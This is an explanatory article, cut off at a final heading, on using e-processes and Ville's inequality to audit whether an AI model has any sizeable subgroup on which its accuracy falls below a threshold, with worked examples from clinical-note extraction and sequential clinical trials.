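# Anytime-valid tests with e-processes for certifying that an AI model has no poor-performing subgroup

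## Why small, adaptively chosen test sets defeat ordinary statistics

An AI model can do well on average and still do badly on some kinds of input, called poor-performing subgroups. Auditors look for these subgroups and, if they find none, decide whether that is good evidence that none exist. Grading one answer may take an expert's time, so auditors use few cases. They choose each case based on the earlier ones and stop when the answer seems clear. Ordinary significance tests do not allow for any of this. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) proposed tests that do, using e-processes (running measures of evidence that stay valid whenever and for whatever reason testing stops).

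One of the audited systems is a language-model pipeline that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' circumstances in 28 categories, such as housing stability, substance use and safety concerns. Human annotators had already labeled 81 notes in every category, which gives 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% by category. About two in five answers were wrong in the worst category, which the overall figure does not show.

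Most auditors start without those annotations. A hypothetical hospital's model is right on only 60% of notes of one awkward kind, which make up 5% of the total, and on 92% of the rest. Its average accuracy is 90%. The hospital requires an accuracy of at least 85% (the performance threshold, q) on any subgroup, meaning any set of possible inputs, that makes up at least 5% of the notes (the prevalence threshold, ε). The awkward notes are therefore a failure mode, meaning a subgroup that meets the prevalence threshold but on which the model's accuracy is below q.

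Suppose an auditor can afford to have a clinician grade 40 notes, and suspects that the model does poorly on a subgroup that makes up 5% of notes. A random sample of 40 will contain two notes from that subgroup on average, and 13% of the time it will contain none. Collecting 20 would take about 400 randomly drawn notes, so the auditor selects notes from the suspected subgroup instead.

Practitioners' guides recommend much the same. Zhou and colleagues put the usual size of a hand-picked test suite at 10 to 50 cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, because early changes to a system tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. Some newer guides recommend more. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, tell teams to annotate at least 30 traces themselves (a trace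 is the complete record of one user session), then have an AI agent search the remaining traces for similar failures. They recommend reviewing at least 100 traces in all and continuing until new ones reveal nothing more. Their longer guide, *AI Evals*, recommends using the labels collected so far to choose the next traces, while including some random ones in every batch in case the current signals miss something. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, recommends 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more labelled samples, and suggests running an automated grader over unlabelled data to find likely failures for people to check.

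The sizes differ, but all of this advice involves using earlier results to help choose what to grade next, and Husain and Shankar also recommend using them to decide when to stop. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it makes it difficult to attach an error rate to the conclusion.

### What an ordinary significance test assumes

Suppose the auditor settles on the awkward notes and, before grading any, decides to draw exactly 20 of them at random. A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may count against. Here it is that the model's accuracy on these notes is at least 85%. The clinician finds 13 answers right and 7 wrong. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad if the null hypothesis were true. A model with exactly 85% accuracy, the lowest the hypothesis allows, would make 7 or more errors in 20 notes 2.2% of the time, so the p-value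 is 0.022.

Rejecting a true hypothesis is a Type I error. The auditor chooses in advance the highest tolerable probability of this error, called α and usually set at 5%, and rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is at most α. Six errors would have given a p-value of 0.067, so the auditor rejects only at seven or more. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) stresses that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The rule guarantees only that the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α.

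Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. If the true accuracy on the awkward notes is 60%, this 20-note test has 75% power. If the true accuracy is 75%, still well below what the hospital accepts, the power drops to 21%, so the test will miss the problem about four times in five.

All of these figures assume that the sample size does not depend on the results and that the draws are independent, meaning that the outcome on one note has no bearing on the outcome on another. A shared fault can break independence. Anthropic mentions several trials failing because the test machine ran short of memory, which counts one fault several times. An adaptive audit meets almost none of the conditions that, according to Patra and Jha, most classical methods assume: a predetermined sample, no unplanned looks at the data, complete reporting and an analysis chosen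 beforehand.

### Stopping when one likes

Unplanned looks at data are an old problem that statisticians have measured well. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock then tabulated the chance of a false positive when two treatments are equally good but someone repeatedly tests the accumulating data at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result. The last column below is a separate calculation for tests that each use fresh data.

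| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm (Pocock) | The same number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Other sources agree. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives 14.2% for five looks and 37.4% for 100, from calculations that Peter Armitage and co-workers published in 1969, and Patra and Jha got 37.6% when they simulated studies with 100 looks. Pocock's figures are for two-sided tests at equal intervals on normally distributed measurements, though Pocock adds that broadly similar results hold for other kinds of data. With right-or-wrong scores on a few dozen notes the exact values will differ, because errors come in whole numbers. (The 20-note test above has a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, well under its nominal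 5%, so an auditor who peeks starts with a little room to spare.)

The inflation is slower than for independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data. If 50 notes gave an unremarkable result, 55 notes will probably give one too.

With unlimited looks, an ordinary test is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis if the model's accuracy is exactly at the threshold. Suppose that threshold is 85%, and an auditor looks after 100 notes, then after 10,000, then after a million, multiplying by 100 each time. At each later look, 99% of the notes are new, so the old ones hardly matter and the test is almost a fresh one, with roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of getting through k looks without a false alarm is therefore about 0.95^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. An auditor who looks after every note makes all of these looks and many more. A model comfortably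 above the threshold is not certain to be rejected, because its surplus of right answers eventually outweighs the random swings, but the auditor does not know in advance which kind of model is being tested.

Clinical trials use corrections for repeated looks at the data. Pocock's correction requires a stricter p-value at each look, below 0.0158 for five planned looks or 0.0106 for ten. In Pocock's example, a comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma, the p-value at the fifth and last look was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so the difference did not count as significant. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, credit McPherson with explaining this remedy clearly to clinicians in a two-page note that gave a threshold of 0.0107 for ten looks.

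Pocock's correction requires the number of looks to be fixed in advance. Later methods, which the chapter *Sequential Analysis* calls alpha spending, let the number and timing of looks vary, provided the decision to look does not depend on the data. An auditor who grades five more notes because the last three looked bad breaks that condition. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, attribute much of the recent crisis of scientific reproducibility to the use and misuse of p-values in such settings, and single out peeking and uncorrected optional stopping.

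### Choosing cases where failure seems likely

Even if the auditor stops peeking and grades exactly 40 notes regardless of the results, the choice of notes still causes a problem that correcting for repeated looks cannot fix.

Suppose the hospital's model is 90% accurate on average but 60% accurate on awkward notes. An auditor who grades 10 random notes, becomes suspicious, and then grades 30 awkward ones should expect an overall score of about 68%. An auditor who becomes suspicious later, after grading 30 random notes, and then grades 10 awkward ones should expect about 83%. Both scores blend the model's average accuracy with its accuracy on awkward notes, in proportions set by the auditor's hunches. The average score on adaptively chosen cases therefore does not estimate any fixed property of the model.

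Statisticians can correct for deliberate oversampling by giving over-represented cases less weight, if they know the probability with which each case entered the sample. Classical methods for active testing therefore require a sampling scheme specified in advance, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A clinician who asks to see another case like the last one cannot supply these probabilities.

Sorting the graded notes by kind and averaging within each kind works if the auditor fixed the kinds, and the number of notes from each, before starting. Otherwise the averages can mislead badly. Suppose an auditor grades notes of one kind until the first error, then moves on to the next kind. If the model's accuracy on a kind is 85%, the auditor's recorded score for that kind will average 67%, because every run ends on an error.

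Picking the worst-looking category afterwards does similar damage. Suppose a model is exactly 85% accurate in each of 28 categories. An auditor grades 20 separate notes per category, then applies the ordinary test to the worst category as though it were the only one. Each category has a 2.2% chance of raising a false alarm, so the chance of at least one across all 28 is 46%. The auditor used a fixed sample size, so the increase comes entirely from choosing what to test after seeing the results.

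An adaptive audit therefore needs a test that stays valid when the auditor freely chooses which cases to grade and when to stop. It also needs a question that the graded cases can answer. The model's average accuracy is the wrong question for these cases. A more promising one is whether the model does badly on some sizeable subgroup, because looking where failure seems likely is a good way to find out.

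### Finding a failure and finding none

Some answers to that question are easier to support than others. A single failing subgroup refutes the claim that a model is robust, meaning that it has no failure mode. If the hospital's auditor shows that accuracy on the awkward notes is below 85%, the model has a failure mode, however well it does elsewhere. It also doesn't matter how the auditor came to suspect those notes, as long as the test accounted for the search.

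A clean result is much weaker evidence. In the hospital example, a random note has a 2% chance of being both awkward and wrongly answered, so 45% of audits that use 40 random notes will find no such error. The errors that do turn up will mostly come from ordinary notes and look like the scattered mistakes of a decent model. Targeted testing improves the odds only if the auditor targets the right subgroup. Forty correct answers on notes about housing are very weak evidence about notes on substance use, and any sufficiently prevalent set of inputs counts as a subgroup, including sets that nobody has thought to name.

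Failing to reject a null hypothesis also does not show that it is true. Patra and Jha point out that a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small, and the 20-note test, with its 21% power against an accuracy of 75%, is an example. Even for a single average over random samples, with no search through subgroups, showing that a model is good enough takes more data than a typical small suite holds. In an example of Yan's, a product must have a defect rate below 5%, and a test of 200 samples finds 3%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of rates compatible with the data, runs from 0.6% to 5.4%, so the test does not yet show that the product meets the requirement. With 400 samples and the same observed defect rate, the upper end falls to 4.7%.

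A clean audit is therefore some reason to trust a model if the auditor was skilled and persistent, but hardly any if the auditor was careless. Zhou and colleagues account for this with two competing null hypotheses. The model's null is that the model has no failure mode, and rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of one. The auditor's null is that, after an agreed number of draws, the auditor will test only failure modes. The model passes the audit if this second null is rejected.

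## How an e-process measures evidence that survives any stopping rule

An auditor can test both of these null hypotheses with e-processes. An e-process can be thought of as a bettor's running total in a betting game. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, one observation at a time, at odds that are fair or worse for the bettor if the hypothesis is true. No strategy has an expected profit if the hypothesis is true, so a large gain is evidence against it. The bettor's current money, called the wealth, measures how strong that evidence is.

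Ramdas and Wang describe a single bet as a contract between two people, Forecaster and Skeptic. Forecaster claims that a particular probability distribution describes an outcome nobody has seen yet. Skeptic pays one dollar for a payout that depends on the outcome. Forecaster, who believes the claim, accepts any contract whose expected payout is at most a dollar. The payout is an e-value, a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

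### Eight tosses of a coin

A bettor can test the hypothesis that a coin is fair by staking 80% of their current wealth on heads before each toss, at even odds. Heads multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and tails multiplies it by 0.2, so the average multiplier for a fair coin is 1. Ramdas and Wang give a sequence of eight tosses with seven heads, on which the bettor's wealth would change as follows:

| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
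|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | H | H | T | H | H | H | H | H |
| Wealth | 1.80 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 2.10 | 3.78 | 6.80 | 12.24 |

A 5% test rejects when the wealth reaches 20, so 12.24 is not enough. One more head would raise the wealth to 22.04, which is enough to reject.

Ramdas and Wang use this sequence to show how a p-value depends on the experimenter's plan. If the plan was to toss the coin eight times, the p-value is 0.035, the probability of at least seven heads. If the plan was to continue until five heads came up in a row, the p-value is 0.078, the probability that a fair coin produces such a run within eight tosses. Someone who receives the results without the plan cannot tell which p-value is correct. The wealth is 12.24 under both plans.

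This works only if the data include every toss from the beginning. If the experimenter dropped a few early tails, or reported only the best of several batches, no method can correct for that from the reported data alone. An auditor therefore has to record every graded case that was bet on, including those that favored the model.

### What the bettor knows, and when

Statisticians call the growing record of everything known before each draw a filtration. A hospital auditor's record would contain the notes graded so far and their grades. It may also contain hunches and remarks from colleagues, since Ramdas and Wang allow personal judgement as well as data. This extra information doesn't invalidate the test as long as, under the null hypothesis, the next bet is still fair or unfavourable for someone who has it.

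A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only this record. For example, the auditor can stop after the third error or when the clinician wants to stop, but not just before the next correct answer, because that would require knowing a result in advance.

Write E₁, E₂ and so on for the multipliers from successive bets. The wealth after t draws is their product:

M_t = E₁ × E₂ × … × E_t, starting from M₀ = 1.

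Each multiplier must be nonnegative and, under the null hypothesis, have an expected value of at most 1 given the record before its draw. The multipliers do not have to be independent, so the auditor can choose each bet in the light of all the earlier results. Just before draw t, the wealth M_{t−1} is a known number, and so

expected M_t given the record = M_{t−1} × (expected E_t given the record) ≤ M_{t−1}.

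A nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has this property is a test supermartingale. If the two sides are always equal, it is a test martingale. The coin bettor's wealth is a test martingale if the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads only 40% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.84, so the wealth tends to shrink.

Applying the inequality repeatedly, from draw t back to the start, shows that the expected wealth after any fixed number of draws is at most 1. To extend this bound to a stopping time, we can treat a bettor who stops as one who stakes nothing on every later draw. Staking nothing is a permitted bet with a multiplier of 1, and the decision to do so uses only the record. The stopped bettor's wealth is therefore also a test supermartingale, so its expected value is at most 1 after any fixed number of draws. Because the wealth is never negative, the same bound holds in the limit,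 however long the bettor takes to stop. The general result is Doob's optional stopping theorem.

Without the ban on negative wealth, a gambler could bet 1 on heads in a fair coin toss, then 2, then 4, doubling the stake until the first head, and be certain to finish 1 ahead. This strategy needs unlimited credit, because ten tails in a row would leave the gambler 1,023 in debt. The bettor in a test supermartingale cannot borrow, so they can never lose more than the original unit.

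An e-process is a nonnegative running statistic whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Every test supermartingale is an e-process.

### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality turns this property into a significance test. Let α be 0.05, so that 1/α is 20, and suppose that the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Call that moment T. After n draws, this bettor's expected wealth is at most 1. In the runs where the wealth has reached 20, the bettor holds at least 20, and in all other runs the bettor holds at least 0. Therefore

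1 ≥ expected wealth ≥ 20 × P(T ≤ n),

and P(T ≤ n) is at most 1/20. Since this is true for every n, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The same argument with any other α gives a probability of at most α that the wealth ever reaches 1/α.

An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. This bound holds over all looks together, so the auditor can check the wealth after every note and stop for any reason. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) contrasts this with alpha spending, where the trial's statisticians must divide the error allowance between looks. With e-values the threshold is the same at every look, for instance 40 for a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. When Patra and Jha simulated studies with 100 looks, their e-value procedure raised a false alarm in 2.2% of them, against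 37.6% for the unadjusted p-value.

If an auditor runs out of money for grading when the e-process has reached a wealth of 12, that evidence can still be used. Ramdas and Wang prove that a second investigator can start from the first one's wealth and multiply it by the results of new bets, even if the first result was the reason for continuing. Successive p-values are much harder to combine, because the earlier p-value may affect whether the later study takes place.

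The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so a wealth of 12.24 gives a p-value of 0.082. The reverse does not hold, so a p-value of 0.035 does not mean that anyone turned 1 into 28. Ramdas and Wang explain that 1/p is the payout of the best bet someone could have picked with hindsight.

### Why the bet has to come before the outcome

The bettor can use past results in any way. After a run of heads, the bettor can raise the stake, lower it or switch to tails, because past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one. But someone who saw each toss before choosing a side would multiply their wealth by 1.8 every time and pass 20 on the sixth toss with any coin, fair or not.

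Hindsight can also enter less obviously, such as when the bettor waits until all eight tosses are in and then picks the single percentage stake, on heads or on tails, that would have earned the most. For seven heads and one tail, this stake is 75% on heads, and it raises the final wealth only slightly, from 12.24 to 12.57. But for a fair coin, this best-in-hindsight wealth averages 4.25 over all 256 possible sequences, so it is not an e-value.

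Dividing by 4.25 brings the average back to 1 after exactly eight tosses, but after nine the right divisor is 4.46. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that scores corrected this way are not in general e-processes, because the divisor depends on the full sample size. Scores that predict each outcome using only earlier outcomes do not have this problem.

In an audit, the auditor must therefore choose the subgroup and the stake before drawing and grading the note. The guarantee no longer holds if the auditor bets heavily on an error after seeing a mistake in the model's answer.

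### Hypotheses that allow many distributions

The hypothesis that a coin is fair specifies a single distribution. Most hypotheses allow many distributions, and statisticians call these composite. For example, the hypothesis that the hospital model's accuracy on the awkward notes is at least 85% would be true if the accuracy were 85%, 92% or 100%.

A single betting game is enough for this hypothesis. Suppose the auditor stakes a tenth of the wealth on each answer being wrong, at odds that are fair if the accuracy is 85%. A wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.57 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.90. The average multiplier is 1 if the accuracy is 85%, about 0.95 if it is 92%, and lower still at higher accuracies. The wealth is therefore a supermartingale under every distribution the hypothesis allows.

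Sometimes no useful single game exists. One example is testing the hypothesis that a coin's tosses are independent and have the same unknown probability of heads. A bettor who suspects that heads and tails tend to alternate does not know which odds would be fair. Ramdas and Wang imagine a separate game against each distribution in the null hypothesis and count only the worst result. Formally, for each distribution, an e-process need only stay at or below some test supermartingale, which can differ from one distribution to the next. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe the same construction. They add that most problems relevant to clinical trials do not need it, because a single e-value per stage gives a powerful test.

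Suppose the coin gives HTHTHTHT, and the bettor had given the first toss even chances and every later toss a 90% chance of differing from the one before. The bettor then gave the whole sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or 0.239. A coin with a fixed probability of heads gives this sequence a probability of at most 1/256, reached when the coin is fair. In the game against the fair coin, the bettor's wealth is the ratio of these two probabilities, about 61. The wealth is higher in every other game, so 61 is the worst result and the bettor can reject the hypothesis that the coin has a fixed probability of heads.

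This worst-case wealth is not itself a supermartingale. It is 0.5 after the first toss, and if the coin is fair, its expected value rises to 0.925 after the second. But whichever possible coin is being tossed, the worst-case wealth never exceeds the wealth in the game against that coin, which is a test martingale. Its expected value at any stopping time is therefore at most 1, and Ville's inequality still applies.

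Both null hypotheses in an adaptive audit are composite, and Zhou and colleagues test each with its own e-process.

### From Ville's thesis to the e-value

The inequality comes from Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis. According to Ramdas and Wang, Ville was challenging Richard von Mises's theory of collectives, which based probability on infinite sequences of outcomes, and was not trying to help people analyse data. Ville showed that for any event of probability zero there is a betting strategy, fair at every step, that makes the bettor infinitely rich if the event happens.

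Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s with a test that multiplies likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The coin bettor's multipliers of 1.8 and 0.2 are likelihood ratios for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time against a fair one. Wald's running product is therefore a bettor's wealth, though he was designing one particular stopping rule. Herbert Robbins later developed tests that allow any stopping rule, and Ramdas and Wang consider that work the closest in spirit to their own.

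Brannath and Fischer credit Glenn Shafer with "testing by betting", in which the researcher reports the outcome of the bet as a measure of evidence. Ramdas and Wang credit Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen's *Safe Testing* (2024) with a central step in constructing optimal e-values for composite hypotheses. Several groups published similar ideas under different names between 2018 and 2020. Vladimir Vovk, Shafer, Grünwald, Ramdas and Wang agreed on the name "e-value" in a 2020 video call.

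### What the guarantee costs in power

The main objection to e-processes is that they have less power than ordinary tests. In the hospital example, 7 wrong answers in 20 gave a p-value of 0.022, low enough to reject. A bettor who guessed in advance that the accuracy was 60%, and bet accordingly, would finish those 20 notes with a wealth of 10.4, about half of what rejection requires.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample to match the power of an ordinary fixed-sample test. In one comparison, with the anytime-valid tests limited to 510 observations, the fixed-sample test had 90% power and a representative e-process test had 44%. The paper proposes an anytime-valid test that instead uses the data so far to predict what a planned fixed-sample test would decide. This test had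 91% power in the same comparison, and across a range of standard problems it needed only about 2% more observations than the fixed-sample test. However, it requires a planned fixed-sample test, which an auditor who designs the audit along the way does not have.

Wald's test makes sequential methods look much better. Ramdas and Wang compare it with the best fixed-sample test for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. The fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses to keep both kinds of error at 5%. The sequential test rejects if wealth reaches 20 and stops without rejecting if it falls to 0.05.

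| True probability of heads | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections, fixed-sample test (280 tosses) | 5% | 48% | 95% | 100% |
| Rejections, sequential test | 4% | 52% | 96% | 100% |
| Average tosses, sequential test | 137.7 | 234.5 | 139.3 | 76.1 |

The sequential test rejects about as often and needs half the tosses on average when the coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. This is consistent with the other comparison because Wald's test has no limit on the number of tosses, and some runs last far longer than average, whereas the e-process test with 44% power had to finish within 510 observations. An auditor who can pay for only 40 notes has a fixed limit like that e-process test, which is less favourable, while one who can get more notes when the evidence is promising is closer to the situation in Wald's test.

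Ramdas and Wang point out that e-values as a class lose no power, because any 5% test, including an ordinary fixed-sample one, is equivalent to a single bet that pays 20 times the stake if the test rejects and nothing otherwise. But a bettor who loses that bet has no money left and cannot continue. The bets that statisticians usually recommend keep some money in reserve, which reduces their power.

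The usual recommendation, which goes back to John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling, is to maximise the expected logarithm of the wealth under the alternative hypothesis. Wealth is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and maximising the average gain in the logarithm makes the wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the best stake is the 80% used above. The logarithm then grows by 0.368 per toss on average, so the bettor needs roughly 8 tosses to reach a wealth of 20, whose logarithm is 3.0. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the best stake is 20%, the logarithm grows by only 0.020 per toss on average, and the bettor needs about 149 tosses.

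*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* recommends the same calculation for planning trials. Polson and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, it gives the expected stopping time for likelihood-ratio bets, with an error that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the evidence threshold. Raising that threshold from 20 to 100 therefore lengthens the expected wait by only about half. A weak effect, such as a model performing only slightly below the performance threshold, can take a very long time to detect.

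### Where the unused error allowance goes

Part of the lost power comes from false-alarm rates that are lower than they need to be. Patra and Jha's e-value procedure had a 5% allowance and used 2.2%. Ville's inequality gives only an upper limit, so it does not explain the gap. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, replaced the inequality with an equation. For a test supermartingale that starts at 1, a threshold b and a maximum of N draws, it reads

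1 = b × P(T ≤ N) + V + D + R,

where every term is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true.

- P(T ≤ N) is the probability of a false alarm within N draws.
- V is the overshoot, the expected amount by which the wealth exceeds b when it crosses, counting runs that never cross as zero.
- D is the predictable decrease, the money that the bettor can expect to lose before crossing because some bets are unfavourable and not merely fair.
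- R is the expected wealth left after N draws in runs that have not crossed, counting runs that have crossed as zero.

A bettor who starts with 1 and stops on crossing b expects to lose D, so the expected final wealth is 1 − D. Runs that cross contribute b × P(T ≤ N) + V to this expectation and the other runs contribute R, so b × P(T ≤ N) + V + R = 1 − D. Since V, D and R can't be negative, the false-alarm rate P(T ≤ N) is at most 1/b, and it equals 1/b only if all three are zero.

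Overshoot wastes some of the allowance when a bettor stakes everything on heads at every toss of a fair coin. The wealth doubles or vanishes each time, so it can pass 20 only by reaching 32 after five heads in a row. Five heads in a row has probability 1/32, or 3.1%. The first term is 20/32, the overshoot is 12/32, and the other two terms are zero.

The main worked example in de la Peña and colleagues' paper uses the same bets as the eight-toss table, with a threshold of 20 and up to 50 tosses of a fair coin. The first term is 0.7000, the overshoot is 0.2996 and the wealth left over is 0.0004. The predictable decrease is zero because every bet is fair. The false-alarm rate is 0.7000/20, or 3.5%. Nearly all of the unused allowance is overshoot, because a multiplier of 1.8 often takes the wealth well past 20.

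With likelihood-ratio bets, R is also the probability that the test misses a real effect. If the coin here actually lands heads 90% of the time, the test fails to reject within 50 tosses in only 0.04% of runs. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with bets matched to that rate and up to 150 tosses, R is 0.36, so the test misses the effect in 36% of runs. The overshoot is only 0.05, so most of the unused allowance is in runs that have not reached the threshold.

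Someone who agrees to stop after N draws can recover some of this allowance by lowering the threshold. De la Peña and colleagues calculated how much lower it can be in each example.

| Bets suited to a coin with | Maximum tosses | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% heads | 50 | 20 | 3.50% | 99.96% |
| 90% heads | 50 | 16.66 | 4.88% | 99.97% |
| 60% heads | 150 | 20 | 2.95% | 63.95% |
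| 60% heads | 150 | 13.15 | 4.99% | 71.27% |

The gain is negligible for the easy problem and about seven percentage points for the hard one. However, the lower threshold is valid only up to the agreed number of tosses, and a bettor who continues past that number may exceed the 5% limit.

The identity can also justify a lower threshold for a test with no time limit, because the probability of ever crossing b is at most P(T ≤ N) + R/b, a bound that takes only a finite calculation. In an example with exponentially distributed data, a threshold of 20 has a false-alarm rate of 4%, while a threshold of 16 has a rate of exactly 5%. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 16 reduces the expected sample size under the alternative from 120.9 observations to 112.5.

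An adaptive auditor will find it harder to use a threshold below 20. de la Peña and colleagues warn that for a composite hypothesis, the lower threshold must work under every distribution the hypothesis allows. In an audit, the behaviour of the wealth also depends on subgroups and stakes that the auditor has not chosen yet. The auditor can use a threshold of 20 without knowing any of this, so it is the safe default.

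### The same tests in adaptive clinical trials

Biostatisticians have worked on a similar problem for more than 30 years. In a confirmatory adaptive design, investigators can look at the first-stage data from a trial and then change the sample size, drop a treatment or concentrate on one group of patients. They must fix a conditional error function in advance, but not the rule for making these changes. For each possible first-stage result, the function gives the highest probability of a false alarm allowed in the rest of the trial. Its average over those results under the null hypothesis must be at most α.

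Brannath and Fischer show that these designs and tests based on sequential e-values are formally equivalent. At each stage, the remaining error allowance is α times the wealth, capped at 100%. With α at 5%, a wealth of 1 gives an allowance of 5%, a wealth of 4 gives 20%, and a wealth of 20 gives 100%, so the investigators can reject immediately. Conversely, a two-stage design with first-stage allowance A has a first e-value of A/α and a second e-value of 1/A if the final test rejects and 0 if it does not. With α at 5%, the final wealth is therefore either 20 or 0.

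This lets the hospital's auditor finish with an ordinary fixed-sample test at a less strict level. Suppose the wealth has reached 4 and there is money for one last batch of 20 notes from the suspected subgroup. The auditor can test that batch at the 20% level, where five errors are enough to reject, whereas a fresh 5% test would require seven. If the true accuracy is 75%, the final test has 59% power, compared with 21% for the fresh one. However, four or fewer errors would reduce the wealth to zero, and the audit could not continue from there.

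According to Brannath and Fischer, the two traditions differ in their aims. Adaptive designs try to use the whole 5% allowance for false rejections. E-value methods give up some of it so that a later investigator can add to the evidence, or so that researchers can choose the significance level after seeing the data. Brannath and Fischer say that no test can fully achieve both aims. They also show that an adaptive design can sometimes replace an e-value test that leaves part of its allowance unused, rejecting whenever the original test does and in some further cases too. Their method requires each e-value to have a known, continuous worst-case distribution under the null hypothesis, which right-or-wrong grades on a handful of notes do not provide.

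## The hypothesis that no sizeable subgroup falls below a threshold

An e-process is a bet against a hypothesis, so the auditor first needs an exact version of the claim that the model has no failure mode. Zhou and colleagues write μ for the target population, meaning the mix of inputs that the model will receive in use. The prevalence of a subgroup S is μ(S), and the model's average score on inputs drawn from S is V(S). The model's null is then

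V(S) ≥ q for every measurable S with μ(S) ≥ ε.

A measurable set is one regular enough to have a prevalence. In the hospital example, with q = 0.85 and ε = 0.05, the awkward notes alone make the null hypothesis false.

Raising the performance threshold q makes the null harder to satisfy, because more averages count as failures. Lowering the prevalence threshold ε does the same, because smaller subgroups also count.

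### What a rejection means

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that they are only testing whether a failure mode exists, so their procedure doesn't have to find the worst subgroup or estimate the model's accuracy on it.

Suppose the hospital's auditor grades ten notes about housing, ten about safety and ten about substance use, and the wealth passes 20 on the last note. This is evidence that accuracy is below 85% on at least one of these subgroups, but the auditor may not know which, because the wealth is the product of all 30 bets. Accuracy on that subgroup could be 84% or 40%, and it could be even lower on a subgroup the auditor never tried.

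Asking only whether any sizeable subgroup falls below the threshold takes less data than asking which ones do. In *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) chose a similar yes-or-no question for models that predict risks. They point out that methods for identifying the failing subgroups, or for repairing the model, either have no statistical guarantee or typically need at least tens of thousands of observations.

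### The worst subgroup as a tail average

The null covers infinitely many subgroups, but it comes down to a single number. Let v(x) be the probability that the model answers input x correctly, and imagine all inputs in a line, from the lowest v(x) to the highest. The worst subgroup with prevalence at least ε is the first ε share of the line. If a subgroup of that size leaves out some of these inputs and includes others from further along, swapping them back can only lower its average or leave it unchanged. Making the subgroup larger doesn't lower the average either, because every added input is at least as good as those already there. Therefore

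lowest V(S) = average of v(x) over the lowest ε share of inputs,

and the model's null is true exactly when this average is at least q.

In finance, this kind of tail average is called conditional value-at-risk. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the result for losses, where the bad tail is the highest ε share. It defines subpopulations slightly more broadly, since they can include a fraction of a group of identical inputs. If a population consists of a few large groups of identical inputs, there may be no set with a prevalence of exactly ε, and the true worst V(S) can then be somewhat higher than the tail average, but never lower.

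As an example, take a model that is right 40% of the time on 2% of inputs and 95% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 93.9%. At ε = 0.05, the worst subgroup contains all of the bad 2% and another 3% from the rest, so its accuracy is

(0.02 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.73.

The table gives the worst accuracy at other prevalence thresholds, with the hospital's model for comparison.

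| Prevalence threshold ε | 40% on 2% of inputs, 95% elsewhere | Hospital's model (60% on 5%, 92% elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 60% |
| 5% | 73% | 60% |
| 10% | 84% | 76% |
| 25% | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 100% (overall accuracy) | 93.9% | 90.4% |

With q at 85%, both models have a failure mode at ε = 0.05 and neither has one at ε = 0.25. The choice of ε can also change which model looks worse. The model with the better overall accuracy looks worse at ε = 0.02, but the hospital's model looks worse at ε = 0.05.

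The size threshold ε also matters for the real clinical-notes pipeline that Zhou and colleagues audited. Each of its 28 categories accounts for 3.6% of the comparisons, so at ε = 0.05 the worst category, with 58% accuracy, is too small to count alone. Combined with the next worst, which has 68% accuracy, it forms a subgroup that is large enough to count, with 7.1% prevalence and 63% accuracy.

### Which sets of inputs should count

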